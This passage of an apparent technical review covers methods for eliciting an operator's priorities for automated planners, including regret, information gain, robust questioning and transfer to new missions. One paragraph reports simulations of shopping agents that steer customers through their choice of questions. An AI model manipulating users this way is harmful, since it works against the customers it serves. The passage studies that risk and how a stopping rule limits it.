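These numbers are small compared with the number of rewards but far above the dozen questions that people answered comfortably in Toubia, Hauser and Simester's pretests. People in Huber and colleagues' study made two-way choices at a pace of 12 seconds each. At that pace, 50 answers would take ten minutes and 100 would take twenty. Questions about rewards would probably take longer, because Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each one into a standard gamble.

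Human answers would also contain mistakes. Even someone who is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. People may also confuse the reward for a step with what the step makes possible later. An operator might rate a stop at a well-equipped base highly because it allows a better onward route. The program counts the onward route separately, so it would count that benefit twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their method does not deal with this.

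A study with real people suggests that some will answer about 40 questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked members of academic communities to compare possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six features, such as years of life gained and the distance each heart travels. The 26 people who finished needed 40 comparisons on average (range 17 to 74), while those who gave up did so after about eight. The models built from the finishers' comparisons correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions.

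The participants had fewer unknowns than Regan and Boutilier's simulated users, but the program was designed to estimate all six weights accurately, which takes more answers than picking one good policy. Forty or fifty questions may be acceptable for an expert setting up a tool to use for months, but would be far too many before each mission.

### Offering several plans

A planner can avoid some of these questions by returning a short list of plans. In the earlier example, a list of X and W would suit every operator, because for any *a* between 2 and 10, one of the two is the best plan. Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient Exact Computation*, choose the list that minimizes how much worse its best plan could be than the best plan available. This gap is zero for X and W together and 12 for the best single plan. The operator's choice from the list also reveals something about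 their priorities, and Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general conditions, the best list to recommend is also the best one to use as a question.

Nguyen and colleagues developed two ways of building such lists in 2011. If the planner knows nothing about what the user wants, it looks for plans that differ as much as possible. One measure of difference is the share of actions that two plans don't have in common. If one plan uses actions 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 1, 2 and 4, they share two of the four actions, so the distance is 0.5. Other measures compare the states that the plans pass through or the way one action makes another possible. All of these measures rely on the assumption that plans that look different are less likely to be equally good for the user. This assumption can fail if, for example, two cargo plans differ in every refuelling stop but the operator doesn't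 care which stops the aircraft uses.

If the planner knows which features matter but not how much, it can do better. Nguyen and colleagues give the weight on a plan's duration a probability distribution, with the rest of the weight on cost. They then look for the list whose best plan has the lowest average penalty. Their example has seven plans, of which only three are ever the best:

| Plan | Duration | Cost | Best when the weight on duration is |
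|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | Above 0.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | Between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | Below 0.67 |

If all weights are equally likely, offering only plan 7 gives an average penalty of 8.50. Adding plan 1 lowers it to 7.36, but adding plan 3 as well lowers it only to 7.32, so most of the benefit comes from one well-chosen alternative. A planner should not simply pick weights at random and find the best plan for each, because in this example two thirds of its attempts would return plan 7.

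On 57 of 60 benchmark problems, a method that considered the plans already on the list found lists with a lower average penalty than a planner that sought only variety. The method was designed to minimise this penalty. The researchers did not test whether people found the lists useful.

### Narrowing the options with limits and targets

The operator can also guide the planner's search by setting bounds on a plan's features, instead of choosing from a list. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called Active-MoSH. A hard bound is a limit that a feature must meet, and a soft bound is a target for it. In brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body near a tumour, a clinician might want the dose to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse anything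 below 90%. The clinician might also set a target and a limit for the dose to the bladder.

The system shows a few plans that fit the bounds. The clinician adjusts one bound, and the system updates its estimates of the bounds and the weights, then shows more plans. It treats the bounds the clinician enters as imprecise. On the cargo mission, a hard bound of four hours of lateness would remove plan W and reduce plan X's largest regret from 14 to 4.

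A bound that is too strict can hide a plan the operator would have liked, as happened with the travellers' restaurant ratings. Active-MoSH therefore relaxes a hard bound slightly and looks for plans that would be noticeably better on another feature. If it finds one, it shows the plan to the user.

Chen and colleagues had 21 online workers choose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. After two rounds, people using the bounds had found better covers than people making pairwise comparisons. They also trusted the system more and thought it let them express more, but they rated the mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for people making comparisons. In a separate test, people using the version that checked for overlooked options spent less time searching after finding a good cover.

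The researchers also had one expert plan treatments for three past cervical cancer patients, with 30 minutes for each. They scored each plan by dividing its result on each of six features by that of the plan clinicians had approved, then averaging the six ratios. Plans made with the bounds scored 1.11, and plans made with pairwise comparisons scored 0.80. In one case, a plan made with the bounds covered more of the tumour than the approved plan and gave the bladder a lower dose. These results are promising for experts who already think in terms of limits and targets. However, only one expert took part, and the score counts all six features equally, which may not match the expert's priorities.

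### When to stop asking

The program also uses the largest regret to decide when to stop asking questions. The operator or programmer sets a tolerance, and the program stops once some plan's largest regret is within it. Suppose the tolerance is two flying hours and only plans X and Y are available. Plan X's largest regret is 4, so the program asks another question. If the answer shows that *a* is at least 3, plan X's largest regret falls to 2 and the program can stop, even though *a* could still be anything from 3 to 10.

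*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this rule in simulations of shopping agents that could steer customers by choosing which question to ask. After one neutral question, the largest regret was within the tolerance in 34 of 40 cases. After a question chosen to influence the customer, it was within the tolerance in only 16, and the program asked a neutral question in the other 24. The average regret then fell to 0.0008, the same as if the program had asked the neutral question first. But the rule also led to more questions and often held back a product that would have been good for the customer.

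Waiting for a guarantee generally means asking extra questions. Regan and Boutilier's program typically had a near-optimal policy well before it could prove that the policy was near-optimal. A simpler rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions, as one version of the method in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) does. This limits the expert's work but doesn't guarantee the quality of the decision. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, recommend weighing the effort of another answer against how much it could improve the decision. By that standard, a tolerance of two flying hours might be right for a routine flight but too strict when the aircraft has to leave in ten minutes.

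The guarantee covers only the plans the program has compared. If the planner finds plan W after the program has stopped, plan X's largest regret must be recalculated.

It also holds only if the operator's true priorities are in the feasible set. Suppose the operator's *a* is 10, but a careless answer narrows the program's range for *a* to between 2 and 3. Plan Y is better than plan X everywhere in that range, so the program picks plan Y and reports a largest regret of zero. The operator's actual regret is 12 flying hours. The same thing can happen even if the operator answers every question correctly, if the programmer's starting range was too narrow or the utility function has the wrong form.

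To allow for small errors, Zilberstein and colleagues describe treating a person's preference for one option as evidence only that it is not worse than the other by more than some margin. With a margin of one flying hour, choosing plan 3 over plan 1 on the original cargo mission would show that *a* is at least 1, instead of at least 2. Because the ranges are wider, more questions are needed before the largest regret is within the tolerance, and an answer wrong by more than the margin can still exclude the true weights.

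## Choosing the next question

People can comfortably answer only about a dozen comparisons, so a program has to choose them carefully. Working out the best sequence of questions takes too much computation, so most methods choose one question at a time. They score the possible comparisons, ask the one with the best score, update the weights and repeat. The methods differ mainly in how they score a comparison.

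### What random questions waste

Suppose again that *a*, the number of extra flying hours the operator would accept to avoid an hour of lateness, is between 2 and 10. A comparison between two plans that differ only in lateness and flying hours tests whether *a* is above some cutoff. If one plan is an hour late and the other is on time but takes six more flying hours, the cutoff is 6.

A program that picks two plans at random will often ask a question whose answer is already predictable. If one plan is later and spends longer in the air, every operator prefers the other. If the cutoff is 15, every operator with an *a* of 10 or less gives the same answer. With cutoffs spread evenly between 0 and 20, 60% of random questions would be wasted in this way.

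Random questions are inefficient even when their cutoffs fall between 2 and 10 flying hours. Four questions that each halve this range shrink it from 8 hours to half an hour, while four with random cutoffs leave 2.7 hours on average.

Of the methods reviewed in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), only two considered uncertainty about the user's preferences when choosing questions. The rest asked at random, showed a varied selection of plans, or always asked about the best plan so far. Always asking about the best plan can leave a program stuck on one that beats similar plans but not a very different one.

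### Volume removal and identical plans

Volume removal picks the comparison that should rule out the largest part of the feasible set. Let *p* be the share of the feasible set that favours plan *x* over plan *y*. If the operator picks *x*, the other 1 − *p* goes, and if they pick *y*, *p* goes. The expected share removed is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is highest, at one half, when *p* is one half. For a range of 2 to 10, that means a cutoff of 6.

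When operators can make mistakes, an answer makes weights less likely instead of removing them. The procedure becomes:

1. Draw a large sample of weights from the posterior.
2. For each candidate pair of plans, calculate the chance that an operator with each set of weights would pick *x*, and average these chances to get *p*.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest 2*p*(1 − *p*).
4. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat.

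Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, found a flaw in this. If both plans in a pair are the same, every possible operator has a 50% chance of picking either one, so *p* is one half and the pair gets the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. The score depends only on the average probability, so it can't distinguish a pair where operators firmly prefer different plans from one where they are all indifferent.

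A programmer can exclude questions whose two options are identical, but questions with nearly identical options score just as well. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a self-driving car needs to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Trying to halve that range leads it to ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which nobody could answer reliably.

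### Information gain

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the operator's own uncertainty. Let *p*(*w*) be the chance that an operator with weights *w* picks plan *x*, and let *p* again be the average over all the possible weights. Then

information gain = *H*(*p*) − the average of *H*(*p*(*w*))

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the operator would be. A good question is therefore one the operator can answer easily but whose answer the program can't predict. The procedure is the same as for volume removal except for the score in step 3, and it takes about as much computation.

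For example, suppose *a* is equally likely to be 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the sensitivity β is 0.5. The pairs below differ in how far apart their two plans are. Every pair has a 50% chance of either answer, and all but the identical pair have a cutoff of 6.

| Extra lateness of one plan | Extra flying time of the other | Chance of picking the punctual plan if *a* is 3, 5, 7, 9 | Expected share removed | Information gain (bits) |
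|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 46%, 49%, 51%, 54% | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 18%, 38%, 62%, 82% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 hours | 24 hours | 0.2%, 12%, 88%, 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Volume removal gives all four pairs the same score, while information gain favours the pair with the biggest differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, states the general rule that a comparison is informative when the options differ a lot and the answer is not nearly certain. In planning, however, this rule pushes the program towards extreme plans, where a weighted sum is least trustworthy. For example, a load that is four hours late may also miss its onward truck.

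Measuring each question's information gain in bits also gives a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the four-hour comparison in the table is worth asking but the one-hour comparison is not. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the expert's time is worth.

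Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in 2020 tests on simulated users whose true weights they knew. With information gain, they learned the weights faster on all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

They then tested both scores on people. Fifteen participants judged the behaviour of a simulated car and a simulated robot that threw objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in shuffled order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of those two tasks, they compared the behaviours the program had learned from each set of answers and significantly preferred the one learned from the information-gain answers.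 The rate of wrong answers couldn't be measured, because nobody knows a person's true weights. Participants ranked the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, so an operator's answers may be less consistent than theirs.

More recent work has found limits to information gain. In simulations of a person working with a robot, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reduced errors in predicting preferences to 10% with 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that combined information gain with another criterion. Even the lowest of these is far more than an expert would answer. The advantage of information gain also disappeared as the number of features grew, and with the most features it needed more questions than random choice.

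Choosing questions by information gain can also discourage the person answering. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach favours options that are tied under the current estimate and otherwise as different as possible. Once the estimate is nearly right, those options tend to be mediocre, so the person sees no improvement even though the program is still learning. The paper's method instead draws candidates from around the best behaviour so far, clusters them and shows the centre of each cluster. People who used it to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small robot to make gestures preferred it to the alternatives. An operator with a deadline would probably care about this too, since each question would also show plans worth using.

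### Questions that could change the plan

Learning as much as possible about the weights is different from learning what is needed to choose a plan. In the earlier example, plan X is on time and uses 50 flying hours, while plan Y is two hours late and uses 42. Plan X is better if *a* is above 4. The table shows the minimax-regret plan after each answer and that plan's largest possible regret in flying hours. It assumes that every value of *a* from 2 to 10 is equally likely and that the operator answers correctly.

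| Question | Information gain (bits) | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *a* above 3? | 0.54 | Plan X, 2 | Plan Y, 0 |
| Is *a* above 4? | 0.81 | Plan X, 0 | Plan Y, 0 |
| Is *a* above 6? | 1.00 | Plan X, 0 | Either plan, 4 |
| Is *a* above 8? | 0.81 | Plan X, 0 | Plan X, 4 |

Asking whether *a* is above 6 halves the range and yields the most information. But half the time the answer is no, leaving a range of 2 to 6. Each plan could then be worse than the other by up to four flying hours, and their average utilities are equal, so the planner is no closer to a decision. Asking whether *a* is above 4 leaves a slightly wider range on average, but either answer settles the choice. The simplest way to ask this is to show the operator plans X and Y.

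With many plans, the program needs a way to find such questions. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library of question-selection methods, describe one by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that looks for the largest regret between two possible operators:

1. Find two sets of weights, *w* and *v*, that both fit the answers so far.
2. Have the planner find *x*, the best plan for *w*, and *y*, the best plan for *v*.
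3. Measure how much each operator would lose by getting the other's plan. A simple measure is [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] under *w* plus [*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*)] under *v*.
4. Show the operator the pair of plans for which this loss is largest, giving more weight to likely operators.

Suppose the planner also has plan W, which is six hours late and needs only 24 flying hours. The best plan is W if *a* is 2 and X if *a* is 10. The operator with an *a* of 2 would lose 14 flying hours by getting plan X, and the one with an *a* of 10 would lose 34 by getting plan W, a total of 48. No other pair of operators would lose more in total. The program therefore shows plans W and X, and the answer reveals whether *a* is above 4⅓. This is enough to identify the best plan, because no possible operator likes plan Y best.

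*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the same idea in medicine. It selects comparisons for clinicians by how much their answers should reveal about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable. That share determines the best treatment policy, so the program doesn't need to estimate every weight precisely.

A score also has to match the purpose of the questions. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) simulated programs that had a fixed number of questions. Choosing questions adaptively reduced regret substantially in every scenario when the program fitted a logistic model to the pairs, but scores developed for other purposes, such as keeping total losses low while learning, did not reliably do well. Likewise, a question about plans X and Y is ideal for one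 mission, but if the planner has more missions ahead, a question that also helps with those may be better.

### Preparing for the least helpful answer

Maximum-regret questions still depend on guesses about which weights are likely. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, avoid such guesses by scoring each question by its least helpful answer. Their program works like this:

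1. For each candidate comparison, work out the feasible set that each possible answer would leave.
2. For each of those sets, find the plan with the highest worst-case utility, or the plan with the smallest largest regret.
3. Give the comparison the score of its least helpful answer.
4. Ask the comparison with the best score.

For worst-case utility, the calculation is

max over questions, min over answers, max over plans, min over feasible weights, of *u*(*x*)

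The version for regret reverses each max and min and puts the plan's regret in place of *u*(*x*).

For plans X and Y, the regret version picks the question of whether *a* is above 4, the only one in the table that guarantees zero regret. The worst-case utility version rates all four questions equally because, after a yes to any of them, the best guarantee is still plan X's utility of −50, the same as before the question. Vayanos and colleagues also found that the best questions depend on the planning rule.

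The method was developed for decisions such as how to allocate scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The program can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, or choose them all in advance. Adapting the questions to the answers gives better recommendations, but a fixed list works without a computer and makes it easier to compare people's answers.

The method also allows for inconsistent answers. Like the approach Zilberstein and colleagues describe, it gives each answer a margin of error, ε, so picking *x* over *y* shows only that *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is at least −ε. If the operator has no preference, the difference is between −ε and ε. The margin can vary from answer to answer, but the sum of the margins must not exceed a budget, Γ.

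Suppose an expert compares two pairs of plans, and the plans in each pair differ by one hour of lateness. One answer implies that *a* is at least 5 and the other that it is at most 4, so no weight fits both exactly. With a budget of 1.5 flying hours, every value from 3.5 to 5.5 fits. The program needs only one feasible set to do this, whereas Toubia and colleagues' method uses many subsets of the answers.

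*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on people recruited online. Participants imagined helping a hospital decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical-care beds when there were too few. They compared policies on outcomes such as life-years saved, overall survival, and each age group's chances of getting a bed and of surviving. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with UK data from 2020 and described each by 16 features. Participants did not see the two features that measured inequality between age groups.

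The study had 193 participants after careless responses were removed. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. For each set of answers, the program then recommended the policy with the highest worst-case utility. In the 21st and final question, participants chose between the two recommended policies without knowing which set of questions had produced each one.

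Of the 193 people, 155 preferred one of the policies. The policy from the robust questions won 94 to 61, a lead of 21 percentage points that chance alone would rarely produce. Still, about two in five of the 155 chose the policy from the random questions.

This was a direct test of whether better questions lead to better recommendations, with people as the judges. The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which suggests that the questions were not too burdensome. But the study compared the robust method only with random questions, so it can't show whether information gain or maximum regret would have done as well. The researchers don't claim that either recommendation was the participant's favourite among the 25. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare, but few had probably made such decisions themselves.

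To calculate the allowance for errors, the researchers assumed that answers vary randomly around the truth. The allowance grows with the square root of the number of answers, so it is only about three times as large after ten answers as after one. They set it somewhat higher than in the original simulations because they couldn't check how consistent real people would be.

### When there are too many plans to list

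With 25 policies, there are only 300 pairs to consider, so Johnston and colleagues could work out the best next question for every possible series of answers before the study began. But a route planner may have more valid plans than a computer could ever list. In constructive preference elicitation, the planner therefore builds the plans for each question. At the end, it builds a new plan that suits the learned weights.

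The usual approach is slow because the planner has to solve the whole problem twice for every question, once to find the plan that looks best under the current weights and once to find a different plan that also looks good. Defresne and colleagues avoid this by preparing a pool of 10,000 random plans in advance. These plans may break some constraints but must still make sense to compare. On a delivery problem, for example, a route in the pool might collect less than the required minimum reward, but it would still be connected.

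Their program picks two plans from this pool as follows:

1. Divide the pool into five clusters of plans with similar features.
2. Choose two of the clusters at random.
3. Score each plan in them by (1 − γ) × its average utility + γ × the spread of its utility, both taken over 25 sets of weights fitted to the answers.
4. Show the highest-scoring plan from each of the two clusters.

A wide spread means that the sets of weights give a plan very different scores. At the *t*-th question, γ is 1/*t*, so the program starts with plans whose scores are uncertain and gradually moves to plans it predicts the operator will like.

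On routes with 20 stops, the time to choose a question fell from 52.2 seconds to 0.004 seconds. With 100 stops, the older method timed out after five minutes, while the new one took 0.05 seconds. Preparing the pool took up to 20 minutes but could be done before the operator arrived.

The new method also needed fewer questions to bring average regret below 10% on routes with ten stops, as the next table shows. Maximum likelihood here means refitting the weights to all the answers after each question.

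| How the program chose questions | Older rule for learning weights | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem for each question | 66 | 25 |
| Picking from the pool | 29 | 20 |

Either change alone achieves most of the saving, so better questions and better use of the answers partly substitute for each other. On the computer configuration task, the full method needed 50 questions and the older method needed 51, but the full method produced better configurations.

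The score rates each plan separately, so without the clusters, the two highest-scoring plans can be nearly the same. On the routing task, 98.3% of the pairs contained similar plans when the clusters were removed, and the average regret of the final routes rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

All the answers came from simulated users, who can compare a plan that breaks a constraint as easily as any other. An experienced dispatcher might reject such a plan because it wouldn't work, and the program could wrongly record that as a preference. Using only valid plans is safer when they are quick to produce. On the computer task, this took about 30 times as long to prepare and gave slightly better results.

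*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) saves time another way, by calculating the best pair of options to ask about instead of scoring every pair. It assumes that people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. When the estimate of that ideal has a bell-shaped distribution, the midpoint of the two options should lie at the centre of the distribution. A planner would still need to find real plans close to the calculated pair.

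The program can also ask several questions before updating. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, developed ways to choose such batches. Batches reduce waiting but usually increase the number of questions. The questions in a batch can't be too similar. For a range of 2 to 10, the three best single questions might have cutoffs of 5.9, 6 and 6.1, but asking all three reveals little more than asking one. Cutoffs of 4, 6 and 8 narrow the range to a width of 2, though three questions asked one after another could narrow it to a width of 1.

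In another test by Bıyık and colleagues, the program took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

### Asking while the planner searches

All these approaches compare finished plans. In *Preference-Guided Planning*, by Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), the planner instead requests advice during its search. It breaks a task into smaller ones until each is a single action, and there are often several ways, called methods, to break a task down. For example, an aircraft delivering cargo might refuel once at a distant base or twice at closer ones.

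When the planner reaches a task, it tries each method for a few steps. It gives higher scores to methods that lead to short plans, get close to the goal and are favoured by the expert's earlier advice. It then turns the scores into probabilities and asks the expert if their entropy is above 0.5. For example, it would ask about two methods that look equally good, but not about two with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

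The expert answers with a rule, which can cover just that case or many others. In a block-stacking task, the rule might be to put blocks on the table whenever there is room. The planner treats the rule as a preference, so it can still use another method if the favoured one fails.

Das and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of planning problem, with ten minutes per problem. They compared it with asking at random points, getting all the advice at the start, and getting no advice. Asking when uncertain solved the most problems and produced the shortest plans on average. The advice it obtained changed the planner's decision in 87% of the cases where it applied, compared with 77% for advice given at the start. One reason is that the expert can't know in advance which situations the planner will meet, so some early advice goes unused.

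The researchers gave the advice themselves, however, and judged the plans by length. The experiment therefore tested whether well-timed advice helps a planner search, not whether the planner learns what an operator wants. An operator may well prefer a longer plan. High entropy also indicates only that the methods look similar to the planner, and the operator may not care which one it uses. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 tests, the language models still had difficulty telling which gaps in knowledge mattered.

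### Questions that people can answer

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to avoid asking questions the expert can't answer. In its route-planning task, the user describes what they want in words, and the language model turns the description into starting weights for features such as speed, safety and scenery. The program ranks possible comparisons by how uncertain the answer is. The language model then goes down the list and picks the first comparison it predicts the user can answer, based on what the user has said about earlier questions.

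The simulated users could not answer if the two routes were too similar on the features they cared about most. They could answer about 64% of all possible questions, but only 43% of those the program chose by uncertainty alone. Screening raised this to 58%, so the program's questions were still harder to answer than random ones.

The ranking formula helps explain why. It averages, over the possible weights, the chance that the user picks the less likely option. That chance is highest when the user finds both options equally good, so the formula favours hard questions and would give a pair of identical routes the top score. Information gain subtracts this kind of uncertainty, so it might have needed less screening. On a second task, about household chores, users could answer only around 20% of the questions chosen by uncertainty, and screening added just two or three answers over 30 questions.

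How well the screening worked also depended on the language model. Of the five tested in 2024, the smallest judged answerability too poorly to help. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did best overall.

Since then, researchers have tested easier questions on people. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six questions per task about robot movements. The paper's method varies the robot's surroundings as well as its route, and participants found the resulting questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding than those from the alternative methods. In simulations for an earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), the method learned the true preferences within 15 rounds.

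Starting with a demonstration of what the person wants can also reduce the number of questions needed. In the 2020 simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration followed by 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. But people demonstrate some things more carefully than others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people.

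*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses such gaps to choose questions. The program starts with what it learned about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards its estimates for those demonstrated poorly, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favors the poorly demonstrated features. It also tells the person which features are still uncertain and asks them to focus on those. In simulation, this starting point improved results by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, the starting point and the explanations each helped the program recover the participants' priorities, and they worked best together.

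A cargo planner could treat a log of approved missions as the demonstrations. The explanations are risky, though, because the program assumes that people ignore every feature it doesn't mention. Suppose it asks an operator to focus on rest stops, but the operator picks the plan with worse stops because it is on time. The program would infer that the operator prefers worse stops. Showing two plans with the same lateness, flying hours and crew would avoid this, if the planner can find them.

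## Applying learned priorities to new tasks

Answering questions takes the operator effort, so a planner should reuse the answers on as many missions as it can. It can do this because the weights *a* and *r* can score plans the operator has never seen. But the scores will be right only if certain conditions have not changed since the operator answered.

### What has to stay the same

Learned priorities carry over to a new task only if the features they are based on keep their meaning. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, give the example of a household robot whose owner wants the dishes washed by 9:30, in time for breakfast. A program that records only finishing times would still aim for 9:30 on a day when breakfast is at 8:00, but one that records "minutes before breakfast" would adjust. Lateness could cause the same problem in cargo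 planning. If customers on a new route ask for everything a day before they need it, an hour's delay matters less there than it did on earlier routes.

The scale must also stay the same. Suppose flying hours stand for money, and a rise in fuel prices doubles the cost of an hour in the air. An operator whose *a* was 6 now has an *a* of 3 and should switch from plan X to plan Y, even though they mind lateness as much as before. In this case the program can halve *a* and *r* without asking the operator anything.

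For the learned weights to apply to a new mission, the operator's trade-offs must also stay the same. The missions' apparent similarity doesn't reliably show this. A routine flight to an unfamiliar airfield is a new task, but the operator's priorities are probably the same. A disaster-relief flight may offer the same plans as last week's routine one, yet the operator might now use 30 flying hours to avoid an hour's delay. This is a new context, so the old weights would give the wrong plan.

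Some contexts change how much a feature matters without changing what the person wants. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe a robot arm in a kitchen whose owner always wants to avoid damage. The arm can pass right over the stove when the stove is off, but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. Their program therefore learns how to adjust each feature to the situation, and then learns weights for the adjusted features. To teach it the adjustment, the person compares two situations and picks the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference, for example when the stove is off in both.

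With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But each method had already used 100 preparatory questions, so the method saves questions only when several later tasks share that preparation. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the program how context affected their own preferences, which differed from person to person. An air-mission planner could use similar questions to learn that good rest stops matter more after a long duty day. These questions would not help with the relief flight, where the trade-off itself has changed.

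Finally, the new choices must overlap with the old ones. If every plan in the earlier questions had an augmented crew, the answers contain no information about how much crew type matters to the expert. If no plan was more than two hours late, a weighted sum can still score a plan that is 20 hours late, but only by assuming that every hour of delay matters equally.

### A question for one mission or for many

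Even when all these conditions hold, answers that identify the best plan for one mission may not do so for the next. Suppose the operator's true *a* is 8, and the program starts with a range of 2 to 10. It shows plans X and Y, and the operator picks X. This identifies the best plan for that mission but narrows *a* only to between 4 and 10. On the next mission, one plan is on time and the other is an hour late but saves five flying hours. The best plan changes at an *a* of 5, so the program still can't determine which one is right. If the first question had instead been whether *a* is above 6, the operator would have said yes, and the program could have identified the best plan for both missions.

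This is partly hindsight. If the operator's *a* were 3, the answer to the question about 6 would have settled neither mission. A fairer comparison averages over all the operators the program might face. The next table shows this comparison, assuming that every value of *a* from 2 to 10 is equally likely, that the operator answers correctly, and that the planner acts on the average of the remaining values. In each later mission, the planner chooses between an hour of lateness and a number of extra flying hours that is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10.

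| Question | Average regret on the present mission (flying hours) | Later missions still unsettled | Average regret on each later mission (flying hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Is *a* above 4? (plan X or plan Y) | 0 | 63% | 0.15 |
| Is *a* above 6? | 0.5 | 50% | 0.08 |

Asking about 6 does not help the present mission on average, but it is better for every later one. The gain is only about 0.06 flying hours per mission, so it takes eight later missions to make up for the half-hour lost on the present one. A planner that can ask another question when the next mission arrives should therefore usually choose the question that most helps the present mission. The question about 6 suits a setup session, when no mission is waiting and the operator will not want to answer more questions for months.

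### When old choices fit different priorities

More questions of the same kind do not always help, because some priorities are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited answers of that kind could not determine them. For example, the two operators described earlier, A (*a* = 1, *r* = 4) and B (*a* = 3, *r* = 8), answer alike in a region where every preferred rest stop adds exactly two hours of lateness, because both value such a stop at two flying hours after subtracting the penalty for the delay.

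In a new region, preferred stops might add a different amount of lateness. The next table uses the logistic choice model with a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Lateness added by a preferred stop | Net value to A | Net value to B | Chance that A takes it | Chance that B takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 2.1 hours | 1.9 | 1.7 | 72% | 70% |
| 3 hours | 1 | −1 | 62% | 38% |

If the stops add three hours, A should take the preferred stop and B should not. A program that learned from their choices in the first region cannot distinguish A from B, no matter how many of those choices it learned from.

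About 40 choices from the three-hour region would be enough to tell A from B with 95% reliability. A region where the stops add 2.1 hours would also work in principle, but the program would need about 5,000 choices. So the two regions have to differ in a way that helps determine the unknown weights. A region with different airfields and a different climate would not help if preferred stops still add two hours there.

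Tasks with many steps have a subtler version of this problem. Suppose a program wrongly gives a bonus of 3 for setting off towards a certain base and a penalty of 3 for leaving it. If every aircraft that sets off for the base lands there and later leaves, the two cancel, and the mistaken reward function fits every past choice. The planner is then used in a region where bad weather often diverts aircraft on the way. A diverted flight gets the bonus without the penalty, so the planner starts sending aircraft towards the base when there is no good reason to.

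### Choosing the conditions for a demonstration

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address this problem for programs that learn by watching an expert do the task. They cite earlier work showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. An environment here is a set of rules for what each action leads to. Villin and colleagues add a way to choose environments so that the expert has to give as few demonstrations as possible, which the earlier work does not provide.

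Their program has a fixed list of environments and works in two phases:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until the estimate of the weights is roughly right.
2. For each environment, calculate how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction.
3. Find the environment that would reveal the most about the directions on which earlier demonstrations gave little information.
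4. Ask for a demonstration there, update the weights and return to step 2.

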